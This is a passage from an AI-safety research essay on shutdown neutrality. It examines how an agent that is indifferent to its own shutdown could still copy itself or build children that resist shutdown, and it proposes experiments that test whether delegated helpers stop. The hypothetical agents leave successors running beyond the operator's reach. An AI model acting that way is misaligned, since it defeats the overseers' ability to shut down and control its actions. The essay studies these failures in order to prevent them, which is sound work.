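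The argument is sound as far as it goes, but when an agent copies itself, the result depends on where the designer applies the do operation. Suppose the agent copies itself onto another computer, and the copy needs a connection to the shutdown button. If the do operation applies to the physical button, both members want a reliable connection, just as they want an accurate signal in the original machine. A commenter pointed out that this fails if the do operation applies to the signal instead. Each member then expects the right signal to arrive whether or not the connection exists, so neither has a reason to build it. Without the connection, the copy would never receive a shutdown command, even though it would be willing to obey one.

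### What the neutral agent would build

A neutral agent won't use up resources to change how long it runs, so it has no reason to build a child to guard its own button. Thornley accepts that it might still build children to get more work done, and that these might resist shutdown. He has three grounds for thinking the danger is manageable:

- The easiest way to make a capable child is to copy the parent, and an exact copy would be neutral too.
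- To make a child that was equally capable but not neutral, the agent would probably have to train it, and would then face its own problem of getting the child to do what it wants.
- People can watch for agents that produce such children, and train against it, more easily than they can guard against every possible way of resisting shutdown.

A copy of a neutral agent is also neutral, but only about its own shutdown. It wouldn't give up anything to resist being shut down. Stopping the parent doesn't stop the copy, though, so an operator facing fifty copies has to find all of them and make sure each gets the signal. The parent wouldn't have given up anything to keep a list of them.

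The point about training is weaker, because an agent may not have to train anything. It could launch an existing model that nobody had trained to be neutral, or write an ordinary program with no stop function. The software for the heavy machinery in Soares and colleagues' example could keep the machines running without having any preferences.

The car factory example shows a further difficulty. Suppose that the parent runs for ten steps unless a button press shuts it down after the fourth, and that it values every petrol car its child makes, including those made after the parent shuts down.

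| Child | Petrol cars if the parent has a short run | Petrol cars if the parent has a long run |
|---|---|---|
| Resistant | 10 | 10 |
| Obedient | 4 | 10 |

The resistant child is better if the trajectory is short and just as good if it is long, so neutrality requires the parent to build it. Under Neutrality+, the parent compares totals of 20 and 14, so it would give up almost three cars at each length to have the resistant child. The parent would then let people shut it down without resisting, and its child would keep running. The parent's preferences still satisfy POST, because the length of a trajectory depends only on when the parent shuts down.

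A designer could avoid this by training the agent to value only what happens before its own shutdown, which is how Thornley counts paperclips in his numerical examples. Both children would then be worth four cars in a short run and ten in a long one. The agent would have no reason to prefer either child, so it would leave out the stop function if that saved any effort. Soares and colleagues found the same defect in utility indifference. A better fix would be to count the children as part of the agent, as Carey and Everitt do. A run would then end only when the parent and all its children had stopped, and a neutral agent would not give anything up to build a resistant child merely to make that run longer.

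### Testing whether children stop

Schlatter et al. and Biyani et al. tested whether a model stopped when told to. A model could do well on such a test and still leave helpers running, so the results provide little evidence about the successor requirement.

A direct test would let a model delegate part of a task, stop the model partway through, and count the helpers that kept working. But helpers might keep working because the surrounding software never passed the command on. That would be a serious fault, but it wouldn't reveal anything about the model's preferences. To test those, an experimenter could offer the model a choice between a helper that obeys a stop command and a slightly faster one that ignores it. An agent that is merely indifferent to its shutdown button should choose the faster helper, while a causally indifferent agent should choose the slower one if the penalty for leaving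 something running is large enough.

A test of whether models protect other models needs one more control. A model that keeps a helper running while the helper still has work to do may only be trying to finish the task, like the agent that counts petrol cars. The experimenter would also have to threaten to shut down a helper that had finished its work, so that saving it would not help with the task.
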